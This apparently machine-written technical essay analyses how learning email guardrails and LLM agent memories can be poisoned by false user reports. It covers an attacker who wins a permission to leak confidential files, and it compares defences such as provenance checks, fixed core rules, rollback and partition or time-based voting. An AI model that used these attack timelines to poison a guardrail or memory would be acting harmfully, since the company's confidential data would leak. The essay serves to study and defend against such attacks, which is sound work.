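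Suppose the audit firm's contract begins, and employees file three reports a day saying that the guardrail wrongly refused mail to the auditors. Later, an attacker files three reports a day making the same claim about mail to the consultancy. Assume that the rule has 400 correct refusals on record when each series of reports starts, that none of them involved either firm, and that the rule receives no other labelled cases. Each system updates daily, except that the Hoeffding tree tests for a split after every report.

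| System | True change takes effect | False change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| SafeHarbor | When an unrelated attack lands nearby | Day 2 |
| Hoeffding tree | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| LiSA | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| VEPA | Day 5 | Day 5 |

SafeHarbor is the only system that treats the two streams differently, and it favours the attacker. Even if the company adds the reported emails to the benign dataset, the auditors get no exemption until an attack resembles their mail. The attacker can plant three benign examples on day 1 and send a harmful request close to them on day 2. The false change could happen that same day, but only if the company feeds blocked attacks back into the tree and the planted examples mislead the language model.

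The estimate of three days for the Hoeffding tree assumes that only the recipient field separates the new cases from the old. If the tree checked for a split only every 200 examples, as VFDT usually does, it would split on day 67. If the stated purpose separated the cases equally well, neither field would lead, and the leaf would not split until its tie deadline. Permissions would outnumber refusals before then, on day 134, and the leaf would begin allowing confidential mail to every outsider.

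LiSA's policy has three supporting reports after the first day and six after the second, and the six are enough to pass the gate. This assumes the model writes one policy a day and the rebuild merges the two policies. If a merge counts reports twice, or if an earlier report of a similar leak prompted a local rule, the change could come on the first night.

VEPA activates the permission on day 5 only if the reports continue. Employees may stop reporting once the fallback judge allows the auditors' mail, but an attacker whose mail the judge still refuses has a strong incentive to keep reporting.

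### Why a higher threshold slows both

Suppose two sets of reports are identical except that one names the audit firm and the other names the consultancy. A learner that knows nothing about the firms beyond the reports must treat both sets the same way. A language model may know that one firm really does audits, but the attacker can choose a firm with an equally plausible reason to receive the files.

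A rule that needs k reports takes effect after about k/r days if r reports arrive each day. Requiring 58 supporting cases instead of 13 would reduce VEPA's estimated chance of activating a bad rule, but it would delay both changes from day 5 to day 20. An attacker who filed ten reports a day would still succeed on day 6, so their lead over the auditors would grow from three days to 14.

A threshold helps if something else limits how many false reports an attacker can submit. For example, if employees can supply 20 honest reports but an attacker would be caught after 10 false ones, a threshold of 13 blocks the false change and permits the true one.

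Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proved a more general version of this limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Suppose mail to the consultancy is forbidden in one possible world and allowed in another. The total variation distance between the two worlds, δ, is the largest difference in the probability of any event. An attacker who can add and remove examples needs to alter only δN of N examples, on average, to make data from one world look exactly like data from the other.

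If confidential mail to the consultancy makes up 0.5% of labelled cases and the worlds differ only in its verdict, δ is 0.005. Altering about five cases in 1,000 is then enough to make the worlds indistinguishable. Learning the true verdict from clean random cases is also slow, because so few of them involve this mail. A test that answers "allowed" 90 percentage points more often in one world than in the other needs at least 180 cases, by another of their theorems. Complaints speed up learning because they single out the relevant emails, but false complaints single them out too.

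### Checking where a report came from

A trusted label breaks the tie because it depends on whether the contract exists. Someone with access to the company's contracts could check each new permission once, before it takes effect, instead of checking every report. The auditors' three reports a day would then require only one check.

Checking who wrote a report does not establish whether it is true. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested cryptographic signatures on the memory of a company assistant that answers questions about internal policy. The server signs every entry written through the normal route and ignores unsigned ones. This cut the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. When a logged-in user planted the false entry, the signature was valid and the success rate stayed at 93–100%.

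A system also has to keep track of where its evidence came from when it rewrites that evidence. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks that disguise a planted memory's source, for example by getting the agent to summarise or repeat it. Defences that scored how trustworthy the content looked failed against 68% of these attacks. A defence that tied each memory's authority to its origin stopped all of them without blocking any legitimate action in the tests.

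LiSA's broad policies also summarize reports. Kim and colleagues store the identifiers of the reports behind each policy, so a company could extend the gate to count distinct people.

### Rules that learning cannot weaken

A company can also put its most important prohibitions in a fixed core that reports cannot change. For example, it could ban sending payroll files outside the company while letting the guardrail learn exceptions for other confidential mail. A successful attack would then take effect just as quickly but expose fewer files.

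VEPA could support a fixed core of rules with a small change. The software would reject any patch that edits a core rule, and the existing conflict check would reject any permission that overlaps with one. The weights of LiSA's base guardrail never change, but the policies in its prompt can change its verdict, so it is not a fixed core. Ordinary code would have to enforce the core separately.

Honest reports cannot change the core either, so if the auditors need the payroll, an authorised person has to add the exception. The core therefore suits bans that rarely change and protect against irreversible harm. It would not stop an attacker who wants the guardrail to refuse legitimate work.

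### Trial runs and rollback

In a trial run, the guardrail records what a new rule would decide without acting on it. If the same people file the reports and judge the trial, a two-week trial only delays VEPA's response to both changes from day 5 to day 19.

A trial is more useful if somebody else reviews some of the emails that the rule would affect. Reviewing a single email could show that the consultancy's permission is wrong, because every confidential file the permission covers should stay inside the company. A rule that is wrong half the time has about a 3% chance of passing five random reviews. The trial also shows how many emails a rule would affect, so if three reports a day produced a permission covering 200 emails a week, a reviewer could investigate before it took effect.

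Rollback limits the damage after someone discovers a false rule. Suppose VEPA activates the consultancy's permission on day 5, two confidential files leak each day, and the company discovers the attack on day 30. Rollback prevents further leaks, but about 50 files have already leaked. Rollback works better against false refusals, because employees can usually resend the blocked emails.

Restoring an old copy of the whole rulebase would also erase anything learned since, perhaps including the auditors' exception, so it is better to remove the false reports and recalculate. Nguyen and colleagues give every labelled case its own number and report that checking a rule against one case takes about 0.25 milliseconds. At that speed, rescoring 100 rules on 1,000 cases would take about 25 seconds.

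Deleting the reports would deactivate the consultancy's permission but would not restore the original refusal. The narrower refusal would still have its 400 supporting cases and would still not cover the consultancy. The company would also have to reverse the edit that narrowed the refusal, so it needs a record of which reports led to each change.

### Voting across groups of sources

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could insert false facts into a language model trained on user feedback, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The changes affected every user. Capping each person's reports would reduce this risk, and voting across groups can provably limit each person's influence.

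The method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which was about image classifiers. The method uses a fixed formula to assign each training example to one of several groups, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes the most common answer. Adding or removing an example can change only one classifier's vote.

A guardrail could assign reports to groups by person, so that all of one person's reports go to the same group. Each group would learn its own rulebase, so one person could corrupt only one vote, however many reports they filed. This adapts the method, but the proof still holds because it requires only that each source of corruption reach a single group.

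Suppose a groups vote to refuse an email and b vote to allow it, with a larger than b. The worst an attacker who controls t groups can do is switch t votes from refuse to allow. The count becomes a − t against b + t, so the refusal still wins if

a − t > b + t, or t < (a − b)/2

With an odd number of groups, the vote cannot tie, and its result holds if the number of corrupted groups is at most half the winning margin. A unanimous vote of seven groups to refuse can therefore withstand three corrupted groups, while a five-to-two vote can withstand only one.

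The groups have to learn independently, because a shared memory of reports would let one person influence several votes. Levine and Feizi also fix the random choices made in training, so that unaffected groups always give the same answer. VEPA's rule-writing model uses random sampling, so it would need a similar precaution.

Splitting the reports among groups slows learning. The table assumes three reports a day and seven groups. Each group votes to refuse the mail until it has enough reports to allow it, and at least four groups must change their votes before the mail is allowed. Enough means five reports under LiSA's gate and 13 under VEPA's.

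| Who files the reports | Gate of 5, one learner | Gate of 5, seven groups | Gate of 13, one learner | Gate of 13, seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people spread evenly across the groups | Day 2 | Day 11 | Day 5 | Day 30 |
| Two honest people | Day 2 | Never | Day 5 | Never |
| One attacker with one account | Day 2 | Never | Day 5 | Never |
| One attacker with accounts in four groups | Day 2 | Day 7 | Day 5 | Day 18 |

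Voting stops an attacker with one account, but it also blocks a true change if only two people in the finance department send mail to the auditors. An attacker with accounts in four groups succeeds sooner than honest users spread across all seven, because all the false reports go to groups whose votes the attacker needs.

Lowering the gate within each group would recover most of the lost speed. If one report were enough to change a group's vote, evenly spread honest reports would take effect on day 2, as in LiSA, but they would have to come from people in four different groups. A mistaken report could easily change one group's vote, but the verdict would change only if four groups made the same mistake. The method would then be nearly the same as counting people instead of reports.

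If each group needs n reports to learn a rule and N are available, there can be only about N/n useful groups, and the vote can withstand corruption in fewer than half of them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that no defence can withstand more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned reports, and they proved this for several simple learning problems. Learners that need less data therefore allow stronger protection. Wang and colleagues trained each group's classifier more efficiently, which doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could provably withstand on one set of photographs and tripled it on a set of traffic signs.

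#### Voting across time

Grouping reports by sender offers little protection if an attacker can create many accounts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead groups examples by when they arrived, because an attacker cannot backdate a report.

For example, a guardrail could learn a separate rulebase from each of the last seven weeks and decide by majority vote. An attack confined to three of those weeks could change at most three votes, even with thousands of reports. A true policy change would also need four weeks to win the vote, however many employees reported it. Grouping by time therefore stops short attacks, but an attacker who keeps sending false reports for four weeks can change the result as easily as the auditors can.

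#### Voting in agents and their memories

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply a similar vote to language models and agents. They train separate models on different parts of a dataset and have them vote on each word or word fragment. Their method calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output, such as a different tool call. This suits a guardrail, where a false permission may matter much more than a change in wording.

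They could guarantee some tool calls even if an attacker altered up to 0.5% of the training data. In practical tests of hidden triggers, voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every answer requires running several models. A guardrail like LiSA would have the same problem, since each group's rulebase would need its own call to the language model. VEPA could parse an event once and apply every group's rules to it with little computation.

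Sharma's defence also uses a vote, but it draws random samples from one memory instead of creating fixed groups. For each question, it retrieves up to 20 relevant entries, gives the model five random samples of five entries each, and follows the majority answer. If one of 20 entries is false, each sample has a 25% chance of including it, and the attacker needs it in at least three of the five samples. That has a probability of 10.4%, which is an upper limit on the attack's success rate. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

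The protection was much weaker when the memory held only ten genuine entries. One false entry succeeded 37.8% of the time, two succeeded 80.0% and three 92.7%. Sampling also reduced the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%, because the model sometimes missed the entry it needed. An exception in a guardrail would start with even less evidence than this small memory, so random sampling would protect it least when it was new.
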